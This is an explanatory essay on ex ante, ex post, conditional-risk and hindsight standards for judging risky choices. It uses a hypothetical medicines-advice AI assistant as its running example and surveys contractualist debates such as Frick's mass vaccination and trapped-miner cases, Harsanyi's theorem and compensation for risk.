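# Ex ante and ex post standards of risk for judging AI deployment decisions

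## What "ex ante" and "ex post" can mean

*Ex ante* and *ex post* are Latin for "from before" and "from after". Economists, lawyers and moral philosophers use the terms to say whether someone is assessing a risky choice before anyone knows its results or afterwards. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because a developer has to decide on incomplete evidence whether to release a system, and more evidence comes in once people are using it. A release that looked safe in March may look dangerous in June, and may in the end hurt many people or nobody. Philosophers, engineers and courts have conflicting standards for judging such choices. Some of the conflict is substantive, but some arises only because different writers use "ex post" to mean quite different things.

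### One release, four questions

Suppose a company builds an AI assistant that answers questions about prescription medicines. Its staff test the assistant for several months, find little cause for concern, judge that the risk of serious injury to users is low, and release it. Three months later, a pharmacist reports that the assistant sometimes recommends a dangerous dose when a user mentions two particular drugs together. The company raises its estimate of the risk but leaves the assistant running while engineers look for the cause. After that, either some users follow the bad advice and end up in hospital or, by luck, nobody does.

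On the *ex ante view*, whether a risky choice is acceptable depends on the chances of benefit and harm it gives each person before anyone knows how things will go. Judging the release this way means considering each user separately and assessing those chances from what the company knew on the day of release.

Before the release, the company can also start from the possible outcomes. It imagines one world where the assistant works well, another where it poisons a few users, and a third where it poisons many. The company works out how bad each would be for the people in it, and only then weights each by its probability. Philosophers call this the *ex post view* because the company considers each outcome as if it had already happened, even though the release is still to come.

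The pharmacist's letter raises a different matter because the release is now in the past and any injuries are still in the future. *Conditional risk* is the probability of harm from now on, given everything learned so far. A *conditional-risk standard* requires the remaining risk to be acceptable at every point on the *realized path*, the sequence of events and findings that actually occurs. Under that standard, a good estimate on release day is not enough to justify the company keeping the assistant running in the fourth month.

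The *hindsight view* judges a decision by its actual outcome, so the release was wrong if users went to hospital and fine if they did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a bridge that has to carry one very heavy load and has an even chance of collapsing unless workers reinforce it. Nobody reinforces it, and the load gets across. On the hindsight view, the decision not to reinforce it was right, which is contrary to common moral intuitions.

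Reassessing a product after release has a long history outside AI. Before carmakers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers tested them in laboratory crashes with dummies representing many body types, including infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly lightly, and engineers substantially reduced the injuries by studying real accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk uses the episode to explain post-market surveillance, which means watching a product for unexpected problems once it is in use. Many jurisdictions require this for drugs and some medical devices. Such a reassessment comes after the decision to release the product and before the next injury, so "ex post" and "ex ante" describe it equally well, which is a good reason to use neither term.

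### Probability on the evidence

Every question except the hindsight one needs probabilities, and "probability" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and physical chances that exist whatever anyone thinks, like the chance that a radium atom decays within a given time. The useful meaning for a release decision combines the first two, so that a probability is the degree of belief that the evidence warrants, as when a forecaster looking at dark clouds becomes 70 percent confident of rain. On release day, the medicines assistant either mishandled the two drugs or it did not. The company's low estimate described its evidence, so the estimate could be reasonable even if the software was dangerous.

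Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between ignorance and physical chance matters morally. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a case in which a government can stop a deadly pathogen by releasing a dust cloud over California that will kill exactly one of forty million residents, the one with a particular genetic predisposition. On the evidence, each resident faces a one-in-forty-million risk. But the person with the predisposition is certain to die if the dust is released, and Steuwer holds that this person can object to that, even though nobody knows who it is. If a truly random wheel picked the victim, no one would have that objection beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sides instead with the philosopher Johann Frick, who thinks it makes no moral difference whether the risk comes from ignorance or chance. A flaw in software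 looks more like the predisposition than the wheel, because the patients who take both drugs are in danger from the first day, whether or not anybody has noticed.

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of fifty deaths, for example, is half a death in expectation. The definition matters because "risk" can mean either the probability of an unwanted event or its expected harm. The second meaning entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975. Replacing a one-in-a-thousand chance that one person dies with a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance that fifty people die reduces risk by 99% in the first sense, but only by half in the second.

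*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6, but given that it has landed on an odd number, the probability is 1/3. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which for the die is 1/6 divided by 1/2. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person who gets new evidence moves to the conditional probability given that evidence, a rule called conditionalization. The company does this when it reads the pharmacist's letter. Its low figure and its higher one rest on different evidence, so the second does not show that the first was a mistake, though it may have been one for another reason, such as the testers skipping an obvious check. Some estimates change more than others. Engineers can treat the failure rate of a familiar component with long records as more or less known, while experts' figures for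 a new type of component need continual updating. Estimates for a new AI system plainly need continual updating too.

### Complaints, and what "after" means in ethics

Judging a risk requires deciding whose losses count and how to compare them, as well as estimating probabilities. Much of the philosophical argument about ex ante and ex post takes place within *contractualism*, the moral theory, chiefly due to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that an act is right if one can justify it to each person it affects. A *complaint* is a person's objection to a choice, measured by what that person stands to lose. In Rüger's example, someone can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Ann's complaint against being left to die is far stronger than any one person's complaint about a headache. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time,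 so they would save Ann no matter how many headaches they could prevent instead. A utilitarian, who adds up everybody's gains and losses, would let her die if that prevented enough headaches.

Ann's fate is certain under either choice. When there is only a risk, contractualists have to decide from what point in time people make their complaints. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes the dispute between the two camps this way. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a case in which ten million people live under flight paths, never fly, and each run a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. On the ex ante view, each of them has a complaint about a severe injury discounted to a millionth of its weight, and a passenger's loss of air travel easily outweighs that. But the expected number of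 injuries is about ten, and if the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is above 99.99 percent. On the ex post view, the complaint of whoever is injured counts in full and outweighs any passenger's complaint, so flying looks impermissible unless victims receive enough compensation.

Both verdicts are available before the first plane takes off. Endörfer warns that "ex post" here refers to the situation after the expected outcome, imagined in advance, and not after the actual one. Readers need the warning because the distinction is sometimes explained in terms that, taken literally, describe hindsight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* uses the example of Bob, a city dweller who benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him, and contrasts the choice he would make in advance with the one he would make "in retrospect". The people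 who decide whether to allow driving have never heard of Bob, but they know that in a city of millions somebody will end up in his position, and they can consider now what that person could say against them.

Steuwer finds the usual labels unhelpful because it is hard to see how a theory "concerned with outcomes" could guide people who do not yet know the outcome. The same puzzle came up in online comments under *Summary: Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, which condenses Curran's argument in *Longtermism and aggregation* about duties to people in the far future. In one example, a hundred million people each face a tiny chance of death from a single catastrophe. A reader objected that either all of them will die or none will, so an ex post verdict should depend on which happens. The reply was that waiting to find out does not help anyone who has to choose. Ex post reasoning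 was developed as an alternative to ex ante reasoning for people who still have to decide. They consider how they could justify their choice under each possible outcome.

The ex post view still uses probabilities because otherwise even tiny risks would rule out helping people. Suppose curing a stranger's terrible migraine carried a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of killing a bystander. If the bystander's possible death counted at full weight, curing the migraine would never be permissible. The reply to the reader conceded that the name "ex post" misleads people.

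### Acts, policies, persons and compensation

The release of the medicines assistant is a single act. People also judge standing policies and the characters of those involved, and decide who should pay for the damage. One standard may not suit all of these judgements.

Frances Kamm's ambulance cases, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, distinguish a general policy from what it may require in a particular encounter. A city might let its ambulances speed to the hospital, knowing that this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. It might also forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road whenever the delay would kill the five patients on board. Both rules save five people for each one killed, yet many people accept the first and reject the second. Asking everybody to agree in advance to a small risk is different from asking a particular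 pedestrian to die now. An AI company is in a similar position if it adopts a general rule for releasing products and later, after receiving the pharmacist's letter, has to decide about patients it can identify by their prescriptions.

Judging a person means looking at what that person believed or had reason to believe. The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* describes Derek Parfit's proposal that "wrong" has several senses. In its example, a man takes candy from a baby for his own amusement and saves the child's life, because the candy contains a deadly poison he doesn't know about. In Parfit's terms, his act was wrong relative to his beliefs but not relative to the facts. An act can also be judged relative to the evidence, as when someone overlooks a label reading "poisonous to infants". The company's testers might be guilty relative to the evidence if the pharmacist's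 finding was in their own test results, while the executives who relied on them might be guilty only relative to the facts.

Two people can also be equally blameworthy even though only one has a duty to repair harm. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, borrows a story from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two equally careless drivers, Fate and Fortune, who each glance away from the road at a shop window. Fortune drives on without incident. Fate hits a motorcyclist, breaks the rider's back, and faces a $5 million claim that bankrupts him. Keating does not separate blame from the duty to repair completely, because a court that finds a driver negligent is also criticizing how he drove.

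Endörfer extends the point to a case in which nobody did anything wrong. Jeb, an Amish farmer living under a flight path, loses an arm to falling debris. If the ex ante view is right to allow air travel, no one has wronged him, but most people would say he should get something. Suppose $500,000 would compensate him for his loss, and each resident under the flight path has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. One scheme pays each victim $500,000 after the accident. Another pays every resident fifty cents beforehand and gives victims nothing more. Both schemes have the same expected value for each resident, and if the second paid a dollar, a resident who cared only about expected value would prefer it. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already had his dollar. Endörfer concludes that ex ante contractualists cannot explain what we owe him.

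Defenders of the ex ante view can reply that everyone has a duty to help the badly injured, whoever was at fault. Endörfer answers that if this duty stops at emergency care, Jeb is still far worse off than he need be. If it is generous enough to make good his loss, it would lighten his burden just as much on the ex post view, which could then permit flying too. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, which is that it forbids less. Appealing to people's dread of an uncompensated injury doesn't help much either, because a somewhat larger payment in advance would offset an ordinary amount of dread. The argument is strong against anyone who wants a single standard for everything, but it has less force against someone who uses each person's prospects to judge whether flying is permitted and what happened to Jeb to judge what he is owed.

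When the question is compensation, "ex post" often does mean after the event, as lawyers and economists commonly use it. *Ex Ante/Ex Post*, a paper for a conference on changes in the law, is about whether governments should bail people out when their risky choices have turned out badly. The users of the medicines assistant who went to hospital may have a claim to compensation from the company even if it was right to release the assistant. In the other ending there is nobody to compensate, but the company may still have been wrong to leave the assistant running after the pharmacist wrote.

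## Judging by each person's chances before the decision

Regardless of who should pay for the injuries, the ex ante view judges the release of the medicines assistant by each person's prospects on the day of release, given what the company knew. That leaves open how to base one decision on many people's prospects. The economist John Harsanyi added the prospects together. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, compares them one person at a time, and critics of the ex ante view mostly criticize his version.

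### Harsanyi's sum

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should rank risky options. It has three assumptions. Each person ranks the options by expected utility, where utility is a number for how good a result is for that person. Society's own ranking follows the rules of expected utility too. And if every person is indifferent between two options, so is society. From these it follows that society ranks options by a weighted sum:

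W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's expected utility, a₁ is its weight, and so on for all n people. The formula has to be a sum because expected utilities are averages over possible results, and society's number has to be an average too. Multiplying would not work. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people a utility of 1 and the other 0. Each person's expected utility is a half, and the product of the two is a quarter. But the product of their actual utilities is 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the average product is also 0. Adding works because the expected utilities sum to 1, and so do the actual utilities whichever way the coin lands.

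The theorem does not fix the weights. Utilitarianism makes them equal, which requires the further assumption that one person's utility can be compared with another's. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a fair coin for a single dose of medicine seems better than giving it to the first patient, although the sum is the same either way.

Anyone who adds up expected harms like this has no reason to choose between the ex ante and ex post views. The total for the people under the flight paths is ten expected injuries, whether one adds up each resident's risk or weights the number of injuries in each possible outcome by its probability. The choice matters to those who refuse to add harms across people, as contractualists do. Frick considers each person's expected utility but does not add these utilities together.

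### One million children

Frick's main example is Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill one million children unless the authorities produce one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralyzed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of getting no protection and dying, and the children's outcomes are independent. Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but doesn't protect the other 1,000 because of their genes. The authorities know who those 1,000 are.

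Rüger puts numbers on the example by setting life in full health at 10, death at 0, and life with one paralyzed leg at four-fifths of full health, or 8. For any one child:

Vaccine 1: 4/5 × 10 = 8

Vaccine 2: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | none | about 1,000, nobody knows whose | exactly 1,000, known in advance |
| Expected utility for a child | 8 | 9.99 | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |
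| Sum over all children | 8 million | 9.99 million | 9.99 million |

Harsanyi's equally weighted sum ranks Vaccines 2 and 3 equally and both above Vaccine 1. Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last, because he looks for the option whose strongest individual complaint is weakest. If the authorities choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1, each of the 1,000 children who die loses a life worth 8, whereas the most any child loses from the opposite choice is 2. Frick therefore prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, even though Vaccine 1 leaves a million children lame to save a thousand. He ranks Vaccine 2 above Vaccine 1 because it gives every child an expected value 1.99 higher.

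The chance that all one million children survive Vaccine 2 is less than one in 10⁴³⁴, so the authorities can be sure that some will die. Frick thinks this is quite different from Vaccine 3, because knowing that someone will die is not the same as knowing that a particular child will die.

### The argument from a single child

Why should a near certainty of about a thousand deaths not count against Vaccine 2? Frick's answer is an argument that starts with one child, whom Rüger calls Ann:

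1. If Ann were the only child in danger, Vaccine 2 would be the right choice, because it is best for her.
2. Every other child faces the same options at the same odds, and adding those children changes nothing for Ann.
3. Vaccine 2 therefore has the highest expected utility for every child, and an option with that property should be chosen.
4. If a choice was best for each child, the authorities can justify it to each child.

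Vaccine 2 is better for Ann as long as life with a paralyzed leg is worth less than 9.99, so the claim about her does not depend on the exact figure of 8. It does depend on treating expected utility as the measure of her interests, which is more doubtful. Suppose Vaccine 2 had a 19 percent chance of killing her. Her expected utility would be 8.1, still above 8, and by the same reasoning the authorities should accept about 190,000 deaths to spare a million children a paralyzed leg. Few parents would accept that risk. A more cautious measure could give extra weight to the worst results, for instance by taking the square root of each utility before averaging. At the original odds, Vaccine 2 still scores higher on that measure, by 3.16 to 2.83, but at 19 percent Vaccine 1 does, by 2.83 to 2.56. Frick's conclusion about his own example therefore holds on the cautious measure, but the general lesson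 that any gain in expected utility justifies any risk does not.

The step from one child to a million is the strongest part of the argument. Steuwer describes it as a chain in which a second person arrives in exactly Ann's position, then a third, and each can be treated at no extra cost and without competing with the others. Someone who accepts Vaccine 2 for Ann alone but rejects it for the million has to explain why Ann should lose the use of a leg because other children are also ill. The chain requires the odds to be the same for everyone, or at least favorable to everyone, and many real products don't meet that condition.

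The case for choosing Vaccine 2 rests on the *ex ante Pareto principle*, which requires choosing an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any alternative does. The principle is weaker than Harsanyi's sum because it gives no verdict when even one person has a higher expected utility under another option. Someone who cares how equal the children end up might prefer a million lame children to 999,000 healthy ones and a thousand dead, but the principle rules out choosing on that basis.

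### From best for each to justifiable to each

The last step makes the argument contractualist. After the vaccinations, the authorities can tell the parents of a child who died that, when they made the decision, they chose what was best for that child. They could not say this to any family if they had chosen Vaccine 1. Rüger calls the argument very seductive but rejects it.

Steuwer uses the case of two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, to show where judging by prior chances can fail. Their doctor knows that one has disease x and the other disease y, but not who has which, and must give both the same treatment. As far as the doctor can tell, Deborah and Eric have identical prospects, so whatever is best for one is best for both. Yet the doctor knows that the treatment will help one at the other's expense. A guardian who knew the losing patient's diagnosis would refuse it. The patients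 can be said to agree on the treatment only because it isn't known who has which disease, and Steuwer sees no reason to give moral weight to agreement that comes from ignorance. He accepts Frick's argument when the result depends on real physical chance, because full information about the patients would not change anyone's mind.

Frick discusses a related vaccine that is useless for some children, whom the authorities could identify only with a very expensive test. He would permit them to skip the test, because they could tell each child that, given reasonable limits on what they can spend to find out more, the vaccine was very likely to help. Rüger imagines that the authorities have tested everyone, found exactly 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help, and then lost the names in a computer failure. Each child's expected utility is now 9.99, so Vaccine 3 becomes permissible on the ex ante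 view. If a technician restores the database, it becomes impermissible again, though nothing about the vaccine or the children has changed. In a harsher example of Rüger's, the ex ante view implies that it is permissible to let a hostage die to spare others a minor disfigurement.

It is awkward for Frick that the verdict changes with the database, but Steuwer's alternative is demanding. Rare side effects of medicines often depend on some undiscovered feature of the patient. If patients' agreement doesn't count when they don't know about that feature, a drug that every informed patient would take today could turn out to be impermissible. Steuwer accepts that the biological mechanism matters in this way, because he thinks a person who once had a real chance of escaping harm has a weaker complaint than one who was certain to be harmed from the start.

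A story that Anatol Rapoport told, without vouching for its truth, illustrates the same distinction. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific during the Second World War, a pilot had only a one-in-four chance of surviving his missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots, chosen by lot, would have carried extra bombs instead of fuel for the return trip and would certainly have died, while the other half stayed safe. The plan was rejected, even though it would have doubled every pilot's chance of survival. The ex ante Pareto principle, applied before the draw, seems to require the plan.

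Frick avoids that result with his Decomposition Test, which requires each separate act in a policy to be justifiable to every person at the time of the act. Drawing lots passes, but ordering a man who has lost the draw to take off without fuel to return fails, because by then his prospects are hopeless. The test also rules out a scheme that would improve everyone's health prospects by picking a few people at random for brutal medical experiments. Steuwer replies that the commanders could get around the test by sealing the planes, so that neither they nor the pilots knew which ones carried the bombs. As far as anyone could tell, every pilot would then take off with an even chance of survival. Steuwer finds this plan no better than the original one, which seems right.

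Even so, under the Decomposition Test, favorable odds on release day support only the decision to release the medicines assistant. Leaving it running after the pharmacist's letter is a separate act, which the company has to justify by the odds at that time.

### Scanlon's change of mind, and James

In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon did not treat a person's objection to being harmed as weaker because the harm was unlikely. He changed his position in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (Scanlon 2013). The exchange was about a theory of responsibility and a difficult example from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Scanlon decided that the difficulty came from how contractualism counts risk, and that the risk of harm should sometimes be taken into account ex ante. According to Rüger, he credited an early version of Frick's article with the change. This limited change does not amount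 to adopting Frick's whole theory.

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, goes further and recommends a fully ex ante contractualism. If people may object to the harm that eventually happens, contractualists have to condemn most public policy, since almost any road or bridge will kill somebody. But contractualism risks becoming ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind Harsanyi's sum would support, if people may object only to expected harm. James thinks contractualists can avoid both problems by letting public officials sometimes add up costs and benefits, but only under a rule that is itself justifiable to each person who lives with it.

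It follows that improving everyone's prospects is not enough. Workers may all be better off with a dangerous job than with none, and still have a reasonable complaint if their employer could afford to make it safer. James also ties the duty to what a decision-maker is in a position to know. The chance of killing someone on one careful drive to the shop may be too small for the driver to think about, but an authority that sets the rules for thousands of such drives can see the pattern and has to take it into account. The ex ante view therefore gives the eventual victim a complaint, though it is that the decision-maker was in a position to know that somebody in such a situation would probably be hurt, not a complaint about the injury as such.

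### One miner against a hundred

Unlike Mass Vaccination, Frick's other well-known example has no option that is best for everyone. A miner named Jones is stuck in a mineshaft and will die unless the company pays for a costly rescue. The company could instead spend the money on making the mine safer for the 100 other people who will work there. This would reduce each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, saving two lives on average.

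Frick would rescue Jones. To see why, suppose there were only one other miner, Bob. Saving Jones from certain death is plainly more urgent than cutting Bob's risk by two percentage points. Each of the 100 miners has a claim no stronger than Bob's would be alone. If small claims cannot be added together, Jones's claim is the strongest, and he should be rescued.

The example bears on an old question in health policy about *identified* and *statistical* lives. An identified life belongs to a particular person known to be in danger. A statistical life is one that a group is expected to lose, without anyone knowing whose it will be. Frick's *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* is about whether to spend a health budget on treating people who already have AIDS or on preventing a larger number of future infections. Frick offers a reason to favor those who are already ill that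 is more than sympathy for people we can identify.

Rüger points out that Frick's method favors Jones because his claim is stronger than anyone else's, and that the company's knowing his name adds nothing to that claim. If the choice were between reducing one named miner's risk by five percentage points and reducing the risk of each of 100 unnamed miners by ten, the method would favor the unnamed miners. It gives priority to danger concentrated on one person. That often goes with knowing who the person is, because information turns a small risk for everyone into a large risk for one person.

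Frick also thinks the case counts against ex post contractualists, who he says would have to let Jones die because two deaths outweigh one. Rüger replies that two is only the average number of miners the safety work would save. The chance that it would save at least two is about 60 percent, and an ex post contractualist can take that uncertainty into account and may well rescue Jones too.

The ex ante view becomes much harder to defend with more miners. If 1,000 people will work in the mine, the safety work saves 20 lives on average, yet comparing claims one at a time still favors Jones. It would favor him even with a million miners and 20,000 expected deaths. Frick concedes that his view here "goes too far." He thinks that at some number of expected deaths, which he does not specify and which might be above or below 20, the company ought to let Jones die. He reaches that answer by appealing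 to principles outside contractualism, and says that the much greater loss of life has to count for something.

Rüger objects that anyone can make this move. An ex post contractualist who is embarrassed at having to choose Vaccine 1 could say that laming a million children is too great a harm to ignore, and choose Vaccine 2. A theory is also hard to test if its defenders add another principle whenever its answer looks wrong. Both points are fair, but most people probably believe that one identified person's peril and the total number of deaths both matter, and that belief is not absurd. The main problem is that Frick gives no rule for when the total outweighs the one person's peril, and a mine owner with 300 workers needs one.

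### Two kinds of release

The ex ante view is most permissive when the people who bear the risk are also the people who benefit. Suppose the medicines assistant has a million users, and over five years it improves each user's life by 0.001 on Rüger's scale. On the evidence, each user also has a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious injury that would make their life 5 points worse, which is an expected loss of 0.00005. Each user's expected gain is twenty times their expected loss, so the ex ante view permits the company to release the assistant, even though it should expect about ten serious injuries. The view would also permit release if, with the same risk to each user, either everyone would be injured or no one would.

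However, the ex ante Pareto principle requires comparing the release with every alternative, including a later release. Suppose another month of testing would halve the risk of injury. Each user would lose a sixtieth of the benefit, about 0.000017, and avoid an expected loss of 0.000025. Waiting is then better for every user, so the principle rules out the immediate release it seemed to permit.

Some users can also lose even when the average user gains. If the assistant is dangerous only to the one user in a thousand who takes two particular drugs, the ten expected injuries all fall on 1,000 people. Each of them has a one-in-a-hundred chance of injury and an expected loss of 0.05, fifty times the benefit. Before anyone connects the flaw with the drugs, those patients' risk, judged on the evidence, is as tiny as everyone else's, and the release is acceptable on Frick's view. Once someone makes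 the connection, they have by far the strongest complaint. Frick's allowance for costly tests would not help the company much either, since users type in the names of their medicines and a program could cheaply check for the pair.

A release can also endanger people who get nothing from it. Suppose the assistant sometimes fails to warn drivers that a drug will make them sleepy, and this gives each of ten million pedestrians who never use it a one-in-ten-million chance of being killed. The ex ante Pareto principle does not apply, because the release makes the pedestrians slightly worse off. Frick's method compares a single user's gain of about 0.001 with a single pedestrian's expected loss of 0.000001, and permits the release. It would still permit the release if two billion pedestrians faced the same risk and the company expected 200 of them to die. Harsanyi's sum would then forbid it, because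 the expected loss of 2,000 points would exceed the gain of about 1,000. The case of the 1,000 miners raises the same problem, and Frick would presumably need the same considerations from outside his method to solve it.

The same comparison counts against deploying a trivial product. If the amusement an app gives each user is half as large as the expected harm it imposes on each pedestrian, the pedestrians have the stronger complaint, and deploying it is impermissible even if a billion people enjoy it.

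A defender of the ex ante view can ask people to consider a general practice instead of one release. A pedestrian who never uses this assistant may use a dozen other products that put strangers at some small risk, and may gain overall from rules that allow them all. That is probably true of many people, but not of Endörfer's Amish farmer or anyone else who stays out of the practice altogether. To justify itself to them, a company has to show that its users would lose more without the product than these people stand to lose from the risk.

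## Judging by what each possible outcome does to people

A company that takes the ex ante view can answer a pedestrian's complaint about its product by pointing out how unlikely an accident was. On the ex post view, that answer may not be enough, because the company must also justify its decision to whoever fares worst in each possible outcome. The main argument for this requirement is that whether the decision-maker knows who the victim will be should not matter morally.

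### Losing and finding a list of names

In Rüger's case V3*, the vaccine will fail 1,000 children, but nobody knows which ones because the list of their names was lost. Frick has to permit using it, because if the authorities may decline to pay for an expensive test that would identify the children, they may surely go ahead when no test could do so.

Rüger then adds V3**, which is certain to fail a different thousand children, also unknown. The authorities have no reason to prefer either vaccine, so they toss a coin, and V3* wins. Before the first injection, a technician recovers the list of children V3* will fail. On Frick's method the authorities should now switch, because the children on the list face certain death under V3*, while every child still has, as far as anyone knows, a 99.9 percent chance of survival under V3**. Rüger thinks switching would be a pointless second lottery that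 favors one unlucky thousand over another. And if recovering the list is no reason to abandon V3* for V3**, having a list from the start was no reason to think V3 worse than V3*. Many people would still want to switch. Rüger grants that people care more about victims they can identify, but he doubts that this is morally relevant.

### Twenty-six glass boxes

In Rüger's harsher example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass, and makes a bystander choose the target. If the villain fires at the ordinary box, the hostage inside dies. If he fires at the other 25, the heavy glass stops the bullets, but splinters permanently disfigure those hostages and leave each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If the bystander refuses to choose, everyone dies.

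If the bystander can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist save her, because she stands to lose 10 and nobody else stands to lose more than 0.5. If the boxes are opaque, and neither the bystander nor the hostages know who is in which box, there are 26 equally likely possibilities, and each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being in the ordinary box.

| Villain fires at | Hostage in the ordinary box | Each of the other 25 | Expected utility for any named hostage |
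|---|---|---|---|
| The 25 heavy boxes | 10 | 9.5 | 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52 |
| The ordinary box | 0 | 10 | 1/26 × 0 + 25/26 × 10 = 9.62 |

Firing at the ordinary box is now better for Ann, Bob and everyone else down to Zeta, so the ex ante verdict reverses in favour of letting someone die to spare the others some scars. The verdict depends on the number of hostages. With 20 hostages, it would still favour protecting the one in the ordinary box. With 21 the options tie, and with 22 it favours letting that hostage die. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", since extra hostages improve each person's own odds. But an extra hostage does not make anybody's scars worse. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that when two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody feels the sum of the pain. Contractualists refuse to add up small harms for this reason, so they should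 be uneasy about a method that gives the same answer as adding.

With a more cautious measure of each hostage's interests, the same problem arises once there are more hostages. If the bystander averages the square roots of the utilities, the ex ante view favors saving the person in the ordinary box when there are 26 hostages, but not when there are 41. Frick also can't appeal to total welfare, as he does when too many miners are at risk, because even with 26 hostages the scars add up to a loss of 12.5 points, while the death is a loss of only 10.

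One could object that the hostages don't have equal chances, because one of them is already in the ordinary box. Rüger answers that Frick can't say this, because the thousand children whom V3* will fail are also already determined. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Anna Mahtani argues that the problem lies in the principle itself, whose definition is incomplete. For example, firing at the ordinary box is better for everyone if the bystander lists the hostages by name, but disastrous for one of them if the bystander lists them by box. If a single favorable way of listing people were enough, Mahtani argues, the principle would amount to a version of utilitarianism. She prefers a stricter reading, on which an option must be better for everyone however they are picked out. On that reading, the principle does not imply that the bystander should sacrifice the person in the ordinary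 box.

### Choosing as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that following the ex ante Pareto principle can be irrational. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both the same medicine. One medicine leaves both boys with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 where perfect sight is worth 1. The other leaves one boy with perfect sight and the other with a severe impairment worth 0.65, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. The second medicine has the higher expected utility for each boy, 0.825 against 0.8. The argument against it runs as follows:

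1. If Teresa knew which boy would lose out, she should choose the equal medicine, because raising him from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more than raising the other from 0.8 to 1.
2. Either Adam will lose out or Bill will, and in both cases she should make that same choice.
3. Someone who can tell that they would rightly prefer the same option whatever they learned should choose that option now.
4. Teresa should therefore choose the equal medicine.

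Teresa does not have full information and can't get it, but the third premise only requires her to see that having it would not change her choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve support this by imagining that each boy has a guardian who cares only about him. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose out and his guardian did not know this, she could hardly justify the risky medicine to Bill by saying that his guardian had approved. If she could easily find out who would lose, she ought to. When she can't find out, she still knows that one of the two guardians would object if fully informed.

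The first premise is easier to resist. The unequal medicine has the larger total, 1.65 against 1.6, so a utilitarian would choose it even with full information. But Frick gives priority to the worse-off child when he knows who it is, so the argument does challenge his view. He could still say that a fair chance has value in itself. Teresa would then be comparing an outcome where both boys are impaired with one where one boy is sighted and the other is severely impaired but had an even chance of perfect sight. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that, if fair chances matter enough, a fully informed person might prefer the risky medicine in both cases.

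Their principle also does not settle the choice when only one person is at risk or when everyone shares the same fate. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would want the risky medicine after learning that he would be lucky and the safe one after learning that he would not. Taken literally, the principle does not even settle Mass Vaccination, because there is a tiny chance that every child survives Vaccine 2, and someone who knew this would happen would choose it. The principle rules out V3*, under which some deaths are certain, but its defenders can rule out Vaccine 2 only with a version that ignores very unlikely cases.

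The right standard may also depend on who is choosing. In 2009 an American task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because for each woman the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have saved some of those with undetected cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think a doctor acting for a patient should not recommend a test if its expected harms to her outweigh its expected benefits. But public officials are also responsible for how health is distributed, and could have reason to spend money making the tests less burdensome, even if this slightly worsened every woman's overall prospects. A company that has promised to serve its users' interests is perhaps more like the doctor than the public official.

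### Ordinary activities and a billion users

The main objection to the ex post view, which James raised about roads and bridges, is that it forbids too much. Barbara Fried, whom Rüger quotes, points out that no conduct is certain to harm anyone, since even a gun fired at someone's head might misfire. A moral theory that dealt only with certain harms would therefore be almost useless. But avoiding every remote risk to people who do not share in the benefits "would be extremely burdensome," as Elizabeth Ashford says in a passage Endörfer quotes.

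Suppose the medicines assistant now has a billion users. Each gains 0.001 on Rüger's scale and runs an independent one-in-100-million risk of an injury that costs 5 points. Each user's expected gain is 20,000 times the expected loss, and across all users the gains total a million points, against an expected loss of 50. But the company should expect ten injuries, and the chance that nobody is injured is only about one in 22,000. In nearly every possible outcome somebody loses 5 points, while without the assistant nobody would lose more than 0.001. The simple ex post view therefore forbids the release.

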